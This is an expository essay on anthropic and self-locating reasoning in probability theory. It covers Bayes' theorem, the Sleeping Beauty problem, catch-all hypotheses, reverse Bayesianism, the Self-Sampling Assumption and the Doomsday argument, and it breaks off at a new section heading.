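# Reasoning from Your Own Experience When the Full Range of Possibilities Is Unknown

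## What must be specified before you can reason from your own experience?

Anthropic reasoning, or self-locating reasoning, draws conclusions about the physical world from the fact that someone is having a particular experience. Philosophers and physicists have used it to argue that humanity will probably end soon, that our universe is one of many, and that certain cosmological theories must be wrong because they imply that we are probably Boltzmann brains (brains formed by chance fluctuations of matter, with random apparent memories). The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the word "anthropic" to cosmology in 1974. The subject spans epistemology, the philosophy of probability and cosmology. Its main difficulty is that the probability of an experience seems to depend on what else one might have experienced and who else one might have been.

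A traveller falls asleep on a winter flight to Nice, knowing that bad weather sometimes forces the pilot to land in Geneva. She wakes after landing and sees snow on the runway. Snow would be very unlikely in Nice, so she is probably not there. Anthropic arguments use the same familiar inference. If an experience would be very unlikely under some hypothesis about the world, then having that experience suggests that the hypothesis is probably false.

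### The ordinary case

To put numbers on the traveller's reasoning, we need a probability space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, following the axioms Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, defines this as a set of possible outcomes, a collection of events made up of those outcomes, and a rule that gives each event a probability. No probability can be negative, the whole set must have probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that either happens must be the sum of their probabilities. The traveller's space has four outcomes: Nice with snow, Nice without snow, Geneva with snow, and Geneva without snow.

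Suppose she thought before take-off that the plane had a 90% chance of landing in Nice and a 10% chance of landing in Geneva. These are her priors, the probabilities of the hypotheses before she takes the evidence into account. Suppose also that snow lies on the runway on one winter day in a thousand in Nice and one in four in Geneva. These are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence on the supposition that each hypothesis is true. Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence:

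P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses. For Nice, prior times likelihood comes to 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and for Geneva to 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The posterior for Nice is therefore 0.0009 / 0.0259, or about 3.5%, down from a prior of 90%.

Likelihoods are usually less contentious than priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that people with very different priors can agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, because they can rely on known frequencies, objective chances, or the fact that the hypothesis logically entails the data. The traveller can look up weather records, but nobody has comparable records of how often conscious beings find themselves in one kind of universe rather than another. The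 likelihoods in anthropic arguments are therefore as open to dispute as the priors.

### When the evidence is your own situation

Even a complete description of the world leaves out some of what a person can learn. David Lewis illustrated this in 1979 with a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), about two gods who know every fact about the world they live in. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so each still has something to learn even though he knows all the facts about the world.

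Lewis's remedy was to replace possible worlds with centered worlds. A center is a particular person at a particular time in a possible world. A self-locating proposition, such as "today is Monday" or "I am the god on the tallest mountain", can be true at one center and false at another in the same world. A self-locating probability is the probability that you are one center rather than another. *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes pure from superficial uncertainty. Uncertainty is pure when all the centers you might occupy lie in one world, as with the gods, and superficial when they lie in different worlds, as with the traveller, who is either in a world where her plane landed in Nice or in one where it landed in Geneva. Anthropic arguments often mix the two, which causes much of the trouble.

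Self-locating beliefs also pose a problem for conditionalization, the standard rule for updating beliefs. Under this rule, a person who learns E adopts P(H | E) as the new probability of H, so a proposition that reaches probability 1 stays there. But a professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should lose that certainty within half an hour, and conditionalization gives no way to do so. The entry reports a general consensus that Bayesian updating needs to be amended or supplemented to handle such beliefs, though there is no consensus on how.

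The traveller would have existed wherever the plane landed. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025) calls such a person a classical observer, meaning one who exists before the experiment starts and whose existence does not depend on its outcome. Statistics textbooks assume a classical observer, and in nearly all applications this is correct. Cosmology is an exception. If there are many universes with different physical constants, only some of them will contain stars, planets and anyone to measure the constants. The hypotheses then differ in how many observers they imply, and the person weighing them is one of those observers. *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), attributes all the paradoxes of the field to hypotheses that differ in the total number of observers, and the reasoning is straightforward when that total is fixed.

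### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) gives the standard small model of this situation. In the usual telling, researchers explain the experiment to Beauty on Sunday, she goes to sleep, and they toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel exactly alike. When Beauty wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

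One answer is 1/2. She knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no new information. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends this answer using Bayes' theorem. The probability of waking is 1 if the coin lands heads and 1 overall, so the posterior for heads equals the prior. Lewis also held this view, and its supporters are called halfers.

Elga's answer is 1/3. If Beauty learns that the coin landed tails, nothing distinguishes Monday from Tuesday for her, so she should find them equally likely. Tails-and-Monday is therefore as probable as tails-and-Tuesday. If she learns instead that it is Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because the researchers can wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and she is then considering a fair coin that nobody has tossed. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as probable as tails-and-Monday. The three possibilities are equally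 probable and cover every case, so each gets 1/3.

This leaves thirders to explain why Beauty's probability moved from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight. Elga concedes that she has learned nothing that rules out a possible world, but holds that her probability changes because her position in time has become relevant to the coin. Others reject that concession. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) introduces an outsider, Prince Probability, who may or may not meet Beauty and who lowers his probability for heads to 1/3 when he finds her awake. For example, a visitor who picks one of the two days at random will find her awake with probability 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so by Bayes' theorem, finding her awake lowers his probability for heads from 1/2 to 1/3. A halfer can reply that the visitor might have found her asleep, whereas Beauty could never have found herself asleep. Winkler (2017),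 in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, weakens this reply by observing that if Beauty wakes and hears that it is Tuesday, she certainly learns that the coin landed tails, although on heads she would have slept through Tuesday and learned nothing.

Counting frequencies does not settle the argument. Over 100 runs Beauty wakes about 150 times, about 50 of them after heads, so heads accounts for a third of awakenings but half of experiments. Betting does not settle it either. Winkler describes an offer, repeated at each awakening, in which Beauty loses $3 on heads and gains $2 on tails. Accepting is profitable on average, because she gains $4 in total on tails and loses only $3 on heads, and a thirder's probabilities recommend accepting. But Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, objects that such arguments rest on a hidden assumption about how much each awakened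 Beauty cares about the other's winnings, and that different assumptions lead to different bets. Thirders have become the dominant camp, in Winkler's judgment, but halfers continue to publish.

### Barlow's two spaces

Barlow, a mathematician, asks what probability space these calculations take place in. Elga's calculation cannot take place in the obvious candidate, the coin's own space, which has two outcomes of probability 1/2 each. No event in that space has probability 1/3, and "it is Monday" is not an event in it, since someone watching the experiment from outside lives through both days.

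Barlow therefore adds a second space for the awakened observer, Beauty, made up of the days on which she might be awake. Each outcome is then a pair of a coin result and a day. The outside observer considers only the coin, which has an objective probability, while Beauty needs probabilities for the pairs. Hers can't be derived from the outside observer's using the axioms alone, so connecting the two requires further principles, and Barlow considers four.

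The first principle, the principle of null sets, is mild. Beauty gives probability zero to whatever the outsider gives probability zero, and she is certain that she is at one of the places where someone is awake. Under the principle of indifference, she treats those places as equally likely once she knows which they are. The principle of equivalent information concerns two people who pool what they know. If the outsider telephones Beauty's cell on Monday and she answers, both know that it is Monday and that she is awake. Neither has anything to add, so they should give the coin the same probabilities. Barlow proves that, for experiments that unfold day by day, this principle amounts to giving future random events their objective probabilities. Lastly, under the Principal Principle, which Lewis named, Beauty's probabilities for the coin should be the objective ones, provided that somebody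 is awake at all.

The three principles cannot all hold, though each sounds reasonable. Let *a* be the probability of heads-and-Monday and *b* that of tails-and-Monday, which leaves 1 − *a* − *b* for tails-and-Tuesday. Equivalent information requires *a* = *b*, indifference requires *a* + 2*b* = 1, and the Principal Principle requires *a* = 1/2. Any two of these equations can be solved together, but the solution always violates the third.

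| Principle given up | Heads & Monday | Tails & Monday | Tails & Tuesday | Heads, on waking | Heads, on learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal Principle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Equivalent information | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Indifference | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If we give up indifference, Beauty must be certain on waking that it is Monday, which few people can believe. Most double halfers, who want 1/2 in both of the last two columns, instead redefine what it means to condition on "it is Monday", which departs from the usual axioms. If we give up equivalent information, Beauty must say at midday on Monday that a fair coin to be tossed that evening has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Lewis accepted this, but Barlow reports that nearly everyone since has found it unsatisfactory.

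Barlow takes an example from John Pittard that makes the difficulty sharper. Four people go to sleep, and experimenters choose one at random as the Waker. Three times in the night, the experimenters wake the Waker and one other person, a different one each time. The two may talk before they go back to sleep and forget the waking. Suppose Ann wakes and sees Bea. By the thirder's method, each has a 1/2 chance of being the Waker. By the halfer's method, Ann gives herself 1/4 and Bea 3/4, while Bea gives herself 1/4 and Ann 3/4, and they still disagree however long they talk. Pittard accepts that result and remains a halfer.

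Giving up the Principal Principle also has a drawback. The thirder's rule multiplies the objective probability of each outcome by the number of observers in it and then rescales, so that heads gets (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 1/3. Applied to cosmology, the same rule makes a theory more probable merely because it predicts more observers, before any astronomical observations are made. Bostrom rejects the thirder's method for this reason. Barlow thinks the halfers' problems are more immediate and more fundamental. That seems right for the coin itself, but the cosmological consequence remains just as hard to accept. Barlow also proves that the four principles are compatible only when every outcome that contains observers contains the same number of them, which supports Bostrom's diagnosis.

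Not everyone accepts the second space. *the solution to sleeping beauty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Monday and Tuesday are not rival outcomes, because on tails both awakenings happen in a single run of the experiment. That leaves only two outcomes and an answer of 1/2. *Sleeping Beauty and Markov chains* (2025) models the experiment as a chain of successive states, where 1/2 belongs to the space on which the chain is defined and 1/3 to the chain's long-run distribution over its states. It favours 1/2 as the answer. However, Barlow's pairs break no axiom, since no single awakening is both a Monday and a Tuesday one. The two-outcome space also cannot express a question Beauty may well want to ask, which is how likely it is that today is Monday. The mathematics permits either space, so choosing between them means deciding what Beauty's uncertainty is about.

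### Four ingredients

An argument from your own experience has to specify four things, and the first is a set of rival hypotheses with prior probabilities. In the Sleeping Beauty problem there are two hypotheses, heads and tails, and the coin fixes their probabilities. A cosmologist has a handful of theories and no coin to fix their probabilities, and the truth may be something nobody has proposed yet.

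You need a list of the observers who might have been you, which is called your reference class. Sleeping Beauty's list has three entries. For a human being wondering about the universe, it is much less obvious whether the list should include people who know different things, animals, or Boltzmann brains. The Self-Sampling Assumption is that you should reason as if you had been drawn at random from your reference class, so you cannot apply it without specifying one.

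It needs a weighting over those observers, and the three middle columns of the table differ in the weighting they use. The choice does not always matter. In a simplified model of many universes with different cosmological constants, Barlow shows that the estimates from the halfer's and the thirder's weightings converge as the number of independent universes grows.

Finally, you need to specify how physical states correspond to experiences. The Sleeping Beauty problem stipulates that each awakening contains one experience and that they all feel the same. Physics doesn't provide such a link, so the model of many universes assumes that the number of observers is proportional to the number of stars. Bostrom considers two similar minds running on computers, one with a faster clock, and suggests that the faster computer produces more moments of experience per second and should count for more. Someone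 who counted minds or elapsed time instead would get a different probability from the same physical facts.

The sections that follow ask which of these four an argument can leave open and still reach its conclusion.

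## When is it enough to compare two likelihoods?

The traveller assumed that her plane had landed in either Nice or Geneva. Suppose she now remembers that pilots sometimes divert to other airports, and she has no idea which ones or how much snow they get. She can no longer work out the probability that she is in Geneva. But if she still thinks that, before take-off, Nice was nine times as likely as Geneva, she can work out that Geneva is now about 28 times as likely as Nice (0.025 / 0.0009), and no fact about other airports would change that. If anthropic arguments needed only comparisons of this kind, people could reason from their own experience without first listing every way the universe might be.

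### The ratio form of Bayes' theorem

The other airports enter Bayes' theorem only through P(E), the sum over all the hypotheses, which is the same whichever hypothesis we are assessing. If we write the theorem for a hypothesis H1, write it again for a rival H2, and divide one by the other, P(E) cancels:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* presents this ratio form of Bayes' theorem as the most basic rule for weighing evidence. The evidence affects the odds only through the likelihood ratio. The prior odds need not be exact. If you think H1 is between half and twice as plausible as H2, and you then get evidence that is 1,000 times as likely on H1 as on H2, your odds for H1 will be between 500 to 1 and 2,000 to 1.

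The ratio can also refute a hypothesis. Since P(H1 | E) is at most 1, P(H2 | E) can't be larger than P(H2 | E) / P(H1 | E). If H1 is now 1,000 times as probable as H2, then H2 has a probability below 1 in 1,000, however many other hypotheses there are and whatever they predict. A strong initial preference for H2 only raises the amount of evidence required. If H2 seemed 1,000 times as probable as H1 at first, it should still get a probability below 1% once the evidence favours H1 by more than 100,000 to 1. So to show that a hypothesis is false, it is enough to find one rival that predicts the evidence much better.

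### What the ratio cannot give

Comparing two likelihoods is not enough to show that a hypothesis is true. Suppose H1 and H2 each have a prior of 0.45, and the remaining 0.10 goes to the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the explanations stated so far is true. Let the evidence have probability 0.2 on H1, 0.02 on H2, and an unknown probability *q* on the catch-all. Then P(H1 | E) = 0.09 / (0.099 + 0.1*q*), which falls from about 0.91 to 0.45 as *q* rises from 0 to 1.

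| *q* | H1 | H2 | Catch-all | Odds of H1 to H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 to 1 |

Whatever *q* is, H1 is ten times as probable as H2, and H2 is probably false. But we can't say whether H1 is probably true, because that depends on *q*. If *q* is above 0.9, H1 is less probable than the catch-all.

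Salmon (1990) gives a historical example in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*. Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a broad range of phases, from a thin crescent to a nearly full disk. This observation had probability 1 under Copernicus's system and 0 under Ptolemy's, which is the most decisive likelihood ratio possible. It ruled out Ptolemy's system but did not establish Copernicus's, because Tycho Brahe's system also accounted for the phases. Tycho had proposed that the sun circles a stationary earth while the other planets circle the sun. His system also explained why astronomers could see no yearly shift in the positions of the stars, and Salmon thinks it was the best theory available until Newton.

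Statisticians have long disagreed about how much the catch-all matters. In a 1962 discussion, published online as Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*, George Barnard argued that we can never list all the hypotheses that might explain some data, so we have no way to make their probabilities sum to 1. He saw no advantage in using such probabilities instead of likelihoods. Leonard Savage replied that we can always complete the list by adding a catch-all, "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" is vague, but thought the method workable if you honestly believe that "something else" is rather improbable.

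How improbable the catch-all has to be depends on the evidence. In the example above, H1 keeps a posterior of at least 90% for every value of *q* only if the catch-all's prior is about 0.001 or less, because the evidence has a probability of only 0.2 even on H1. The less probable the evidence is on the stated hypotheses, the smaller that prior has to be to give the same guarantee. A full description of somebody's experience is extremely improbable on almost any theory of the universe, so Savage's condition is little help when the evidence is such a description.

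Dennis Lindley took a different view in the same discussion. He said that a posterior only ever means "given that the truth is among the hypotheses so far suggested", and that if someone thinks of a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, we can add it. He called the probability of the unsuggested hypotheses ε, the usual symbol for a tiny quantity. Barnard answered that ε might be anything up to 1 and that "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." He also pointed out that such posteriors are hard to compare with one another. Suppose you give each of two pennies a probability of 1/3 of being fair, but considered a different set of alternatives for each. You then have no reason to treat the two pennies alike. Lindley's position is consistent, but it only supports a bet that is called off if the truth turns out to be a hypothesis nobody had suggested.

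### Each hypothesis needs its own probabilities

To compare two airports by their likelihood ratio, the traveller still needs a probability space for each, though not for the other airports. To say that snow has probability 0.001 in Nice, for example, she needs a small space in which snow gets 0.001 and no snow gets 0.999. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) builds this requirement into its definition of a hypothesis as a rule (or a set of rules) that assigns probabilities to all the possible evidence.

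Many named hypotheses fail to meet even the reduced demand, because they have no likelihood until we weight the possibilities inside them. Suppose a biased coin might land heads either 90% or 10% of the time. If we consider these equally likely, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. If we consider the bias towards heads three times as likely, the probability is 0.7. "There are many universes" has the same problem, and so does the negation of any precise theory. A list such as "H1 or not H1" is certain to include the truth, but it usually leaves us without a likelihood for "not H1".

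Adding an assumption to a hypothesis can give it a likelihood. Salmon calls such additions plausible scenarios. Copernicus's system had no clear likelihood for the absence of any visible shift in the stars, but with the added assumption that the stars are enormously far away, the likelihood became 1. The ratio form then compares the enlarged hypotheses, so the prior has to cover the added assumption. That prior was low at the time because the distances seemed absurd. A cosmologist who adds an assumption about how often planets produce life also gets a likelihood, but the prior must then cover that assumption too.

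In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the list of hypotheses is complete, with no catch-all, but people still disagree about the likelihood ratio of heads to tails. Halfers put it at 1, while thirders who compare Beauty to the random visitor put it at 1/2. Comparing two likelihoods lets us leave the list of hypotheses incomplete, but we still need the other three ingredients from the last section. Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield's argument that you are not a Boltzmann brain, which a later section examines, relies on such a comparison, so it also needs those three.

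### Likelihoodism

Some philosophers and statisticians think we should often stop at comparing the two likelihoods. Their central principle, the Law of Likelihood, is that data support H1 over H2 if and only if the data are more probable on H1 than on H2. Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) states this law in order to attack it. On many accounts, the likelihood ratio also measures the strength of the support. The statistician Richard Royall, who defended the law in 1997, used ratios of 8 and 32 as benchmarks. He generally applied the law only to simple hypotheses, which give the data one definite probability. That restriction avoids the problem of the biased coin but excludes most of the hypotheses that people argue about in cosmology.

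*Critical Notice*, a review of the philosopher Elliott Sober's book *Evidence and Evolution*, describes his claim that testing in science is contrastive, meaning that we can test a theory only against one or more rivals. According to another review, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evidence and Evolution*, he thinks we should be Bayesians roughly when we can defend the priors and the likelihoods empirically, including the likelihood of the hypothesis's negation. Otherwise we should ask which hypothesis the evidence favours, not which is probably true. Someone who knows that their list of hypotheses is incomplete may then conclude that the evidence favours H1 over H2 by a factor of ten, but not that H1 is probable, or even that it is more probable than H2, since even that comparison requires prior odds.

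The difference matters because we can always invent a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly. If ten tosses of a coin give HHTHTTTHHT, the hypothesis that this exact sequence was bound to occur gives it probability 1, while the hypothesis that the coin is fair gives it probability 1/1,024. The law of likelihood implies that the data support the first hypothesis over the second by a factor of 1,024. Likelihoodists accept this and say that the first hypothesis is implausible for other reasons. In every anthropic argument, we can similarly propose that the universe was bound to produce exactly your experience, and only a prior can count against that hypothesis.

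Branden Fitelson objected in 2007 that the law sometimes gives the wrong answer about support. Suppose you learn that a card is a spade. This has probability 1 if the card is the ace of spades and 1/2 if the card is black, so by the law it supports "ace of spades" over "black". But it proves that the card is black and leaves the ace unlikely. This is a good objection to the law as stated. It has less force against the ratio form, which applies only to hypotheses that can't both be true, whereas these two can. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, commenting on Barnard, raises the more general difficulty that the verdict depends entirely on which rival you choose, so H1 can look impressive simply because H2 is terrible.

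### How large is the catch-all?

Salmon explains why nobody can supply *q*. The catch-all is the claim that at least one of the hypotheses we are not taking seriously is true, including those nobody has thought of yet. Some of these hypotheses would make the present evidence certain, but we can't get *q* from that because we don't know how much weight they deserve within the catch-all. Estimating *q* would mean guessing the future history of science. Salmon proposes that we compare the theories we have and change our preference when the likelihood ratio outweighs the prior odds. This lets us choose the best available theory, which is often what a working scientist needs.

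Comparing two likelihoods doesn't tell us whether the best available theory is any good. In the nineteenth century, physicists asked how well the wave and particle theories of light explained each phenomenon, without seriously considering how probable the phenomenon would be if both theories were wrong (the "catch-all" hypothesis). David Brewster then found that some gases remove very precise colours from sunlight, leaving dark lines in its spectrum. Neither Brewster, who favoured the particle theory, nor the wave theorists could explain the lines, which later contributed to the downfall of classical physics. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong.

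Abner Shimony thought the catch-all should have a fairly high prior, though he declined to give it a definite number. His view, called tempered personalism, says that any hypothesis scientists seriously propose should get a prior that is not extreme, because science makes progress. But the priors of the stated hypotheses should be fairly low, because science is difficult and the right answer is often something nobody has yet considered. Paul Teller objected that we can't tell how restrictive Shimony's rule is without a full account of "seriously proposed", an objection Shimony later discussed. Someone who follows Shimony can still prefer one theory to another, but should hesitate to call the preferred theory probable.

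Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) supports this caution with evidence from history. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence of the time supported those theories about as well as the accepted ones. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and it threatens any argument that reaches a conclusion by eliminating its rivals. If we therefore raise the catch-all's prior from 0.10 to 0.50 and split the rest equally between H1 and H2, the posterior of H1 can lie anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91, although the odds of H1 to H2 are still 10 to 1.

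The historical evidence for this worry is weaker for some questions than for others. A doctor choosing between familiar illnesses can more reasonably claim to have a nearly complete list of possible explanations than a physicist explaining the origin of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives theories of space-time and of the universe's origin as cases where it may not even be possible to formulate all the alternatives. Many anthropic arguments concern these subjects.

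### Adding a hypothesis later

Wenmackers and Romeijn ask what happens when somebody does think of a new hypothesis. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the legal precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she began with equal priors, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

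Then it occurs to her that her test strips might be contaminated, which would have made five positive results certain. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, whose probability falls to about 0.03%. The careless kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one, so she compared those two correctly, but she was far too confident that the kitchen was careless.

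Standard Bayesian updating cannot account for this change of mind, since a hypothesis outside the original space in effect has probability zero, and no evidence can raise it. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose open-minded Bayesianism, in which the inspector keeps a catch-all hypothesis and separates the new hypothesis from it. In the "vocal" version, she writes the catch-all's prior and likelihood as symbols without values. In the "silent" version, she makes all her probabilities conditional on the truth being among the stated hypotheses. They recommend using the silent version until a new hypothesis arises, then switching briefly to the vocal version to assign it a prior retrospectively and recalculate. They describe the catch-all with sets of probabilities, one of several ways to represent ignorance that a later section discusses.

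They admit that this yields only conditional beliefs. The inspector may conclude that if one of her two original hypotheses is true, the kitchen is careless, but she can never drop the "if". That is a real limitation, but it seems honest to accept it, since an unconditional figure would require a value for *q* that she doesn't have.

A more technical objection concerns the long run. An ordinary Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis can expect her predictions to agree eventually with that hypothesis's. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, because one can keep inventing false hypotheses that fit all the past data and fail on the next observation. The paper's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for evidence already known. Under that rule, the inspector would have to test more dishes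 before blaming her strips. The rule would weaken anthropic arguments more, because their evidence is usually something we already knew, such as that we exist.

### New possibilities inside old hypotheses

When the inspector thought of the contaminated strips, the odds between her two original hypotheses stayed the same. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø made this a general rule in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), which models people who come to consider possibilities they had never thought of. Their rule, also called reverse Bayesianism, is that this growing awareness should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If you thought a film was twice as likely to be in German as in French, and you then realise it might be a drama when you had only considered thrillers and comedies, you should still think German twice as likely. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the approach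 to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Such a person can have a definite belief about how likely a surprise is without being able to say what it would be.

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that discovering a new possibility can change how likely two old ones are relative to each other, so reverse Bayesianism is not true in general. In one of their counterexamples, your partner says she is working late, and you then see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then points out that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. It is reasonable for you to now think an affair less likely, relative to friendship, than you did before.

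The rule fails in this example with made-up numbers. Suppose the visit you saw had a probability of 0.2 if they were having an affair and 0.02 if they were just friends, a ratio of 10. You then realise that, if they are just friends, there is a one in five chance that they are planning a party, which would make the visit 50% likely. The probability of the visit if they are just friends becomes 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116, and the ratio drops to about 1.7. The party is part of the friendship hypothesis rather than a third hypothesis, so it changes one of the two likelihoods. In the inspector's case, contaminated strips were a third hypothesis, so they changed neither likelihood.

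Steele and Stefánsson find the same effect when awareness grows by splitting old possibilities into finer ones. You realise that the film's language might be easy or difficult, and you expect it to be easy because the cinema's owner strikes you as simple-minded. Since you associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller becomes more likely compared with a comedy. They also doubt that the Bayesian can always solve this problem with a catch-all, because understanding "none of the above" seems to require some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which you lack.

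A defender of the rule can divide the change into two steps. You first become aware of the party, which leaves the ratios fixed, and then you learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you have received no further evidence to prompt the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, in answer to similar counterexamples from Anna Mahtani. He argues that we must explain how the set of possibilities changes before we can state a rule for extending beliefs to it. But even if a defence of this kind succeeded, your final odds would still differ from your initial ones. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the ratios should stay fixed when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison, and that the rule may be defensible in settings such as Wenmackers and Romeijn's, where new theories are incompatible with all the old ones.

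A cosmologist can therefore compare two theories without considering a third that nobody has proposed, but her comparison could be wrong if one of the two contains a kind of observer that nobody has noticed. If physicists discover that a theory they thought contained only ordinary observers also produces vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, the probability of an orderly experience on that theory may fall sharply. How far it falls depends on whether she counts those brains among the observers she might have been.

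## Why treat yourself as a random sample, and from which group?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if a lottery had decided which observer you are, with every member of your reference class having the same chance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the SSA as a rule for reasoning and doesn't believe that such a lottery took place, so he has to explain why anyone should follow the rule and who belongs in the reference class.

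### Why science might need it

*The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) quotes a story by the philosopher John Leslie that shows the rule's appeal. Experimenters give emeralds to three people and, several centuries later, to 5,000 others. You have one of the emeralds but don't know which century you are in. SSA gives a probability of 5,000/5,003, or 99.94%, that you are in the later century. If everyone with an emerald bet that way, 5,000 people would win and three would lose.

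Bostrom's main reason for wanting the assumption comes from cosmology. Bostrom (2002) points out in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that the theories cosmologists then favoured describe an infinite universe, in which somebody somewhere will observe almost anything. Astronomers find that the faint radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Suppose a rival theory puts it at 3.1 degrees. Even if the rival is true, hallucinations and chance fluctuations will lead some observers to record 2.7. "Somebody observes 2.7 degrees" therefore has probability 1 on both theories, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. The same would be true of any other measurement, so no observation could count against a theory of this kind.

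SSA avoids this result because it concerns what you observe, not what somebody observes. Nearly all observers who measure the temperature find 2.7 degrees if that is the true value, but hardly any do if the true value is 3.1 degrees. Your own reading of 2.7 is therefore much more probable if the true value is 2.7.

This only works if your class includes people who observe something different. *Observation Selection Theory* illustrates this with two theories about three rooms, each with one person in it. On theory A, two of the people have black beards and one has a white beard, while on theory B, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You find that your beard is black. If your class includes all three people, this has probability 2/3 on theory A and 1/3 on theory B, so a prior of 1/2 for theory A rises to 2/3. But if your class includes only people with exactly your evidence, every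 member has a black beard on both theories, so you learn nothing about which theory is true.

Bostrom also has a version for people who are unsure what time it is, called the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. Under it, you should reason as if your present observer-moment, a brief stretch of one observer's life, were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its class. Suppose a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and he is the only observer who will ever exist. Two thirds of his observer-moments are in Room 1, so at every moment he should assign a probability of 2/3 to being there.

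This version gives several answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, depending on her reference class, as Bostrom shows in the book's next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*. If the class contains only the awakenings she can't tell apart, the probability of heads is 1/2. The class could also include her other waking moments, which are Sunday and the part of Monday after the researchers tell her the day. One of three moments then matches her evidence if the coin lands heads, and two of four do if it lands tails, so the probability of heads is 2/5. If the class also includes a great many people outside the experiment, the probability approaches 1/3. Bostrom sees this as a way of reconciling halfers and thirders, but it leaves them disagreeing about which class to use.

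### The Doomsday argument

Leslie and others have used self-sampling to argue that humanity is likely to end sooner than we would otherwise think. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* illustrates the argument with a row of numbered cubicles. A coin toss decides whether ten people or a hundred occupy them, one to a cubicle. Suppose you find yourself in cubicle 7. The probability of this was 1/10 if there are ten people and 1/100 if there are a hundred, so the probability that there are only ten rises from 1/2 to 10/11, or about 91%.

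Your birth rank, meaning your position in the order of all human births, can take the place of the cubicle number. Say about 60 billion people have been born so far, so your rank is roughly 60 billion. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion, because we die out soon, or 200 trillion, because we colonise the galaxy. Under SSA, with every human in the reference class, the probability of having exactly your rank is 1 in 200 billion on the small total and 1 in 200 trillion on the large one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000 to 1 in favour of the small total.

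Suppose you had studied dangers such as nuclear war and disease and given the small total a prior of 5%. The prior odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of about 53 to 1, so the small total now has a probability of about 98%. You have become almost certain that humanity will end early without learning anything new about these dangers.

The argument only adjusts the probability you started with. If you had given the small total a prior of one in a million, its probability would still rise to only about 0.1%. The exact rank doesn't matter, because any rank up to 200 billion gives the same ratio. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, complains that the usual formulations obscure the general question behind the argument, which is what prior probability you should give to being one person and not another. Some philosophers cancel the shift with the Self-Indication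 Assumption, which applies the thirder's rule to cosmology and so favours hypotheses with more observers.

### Changing the group

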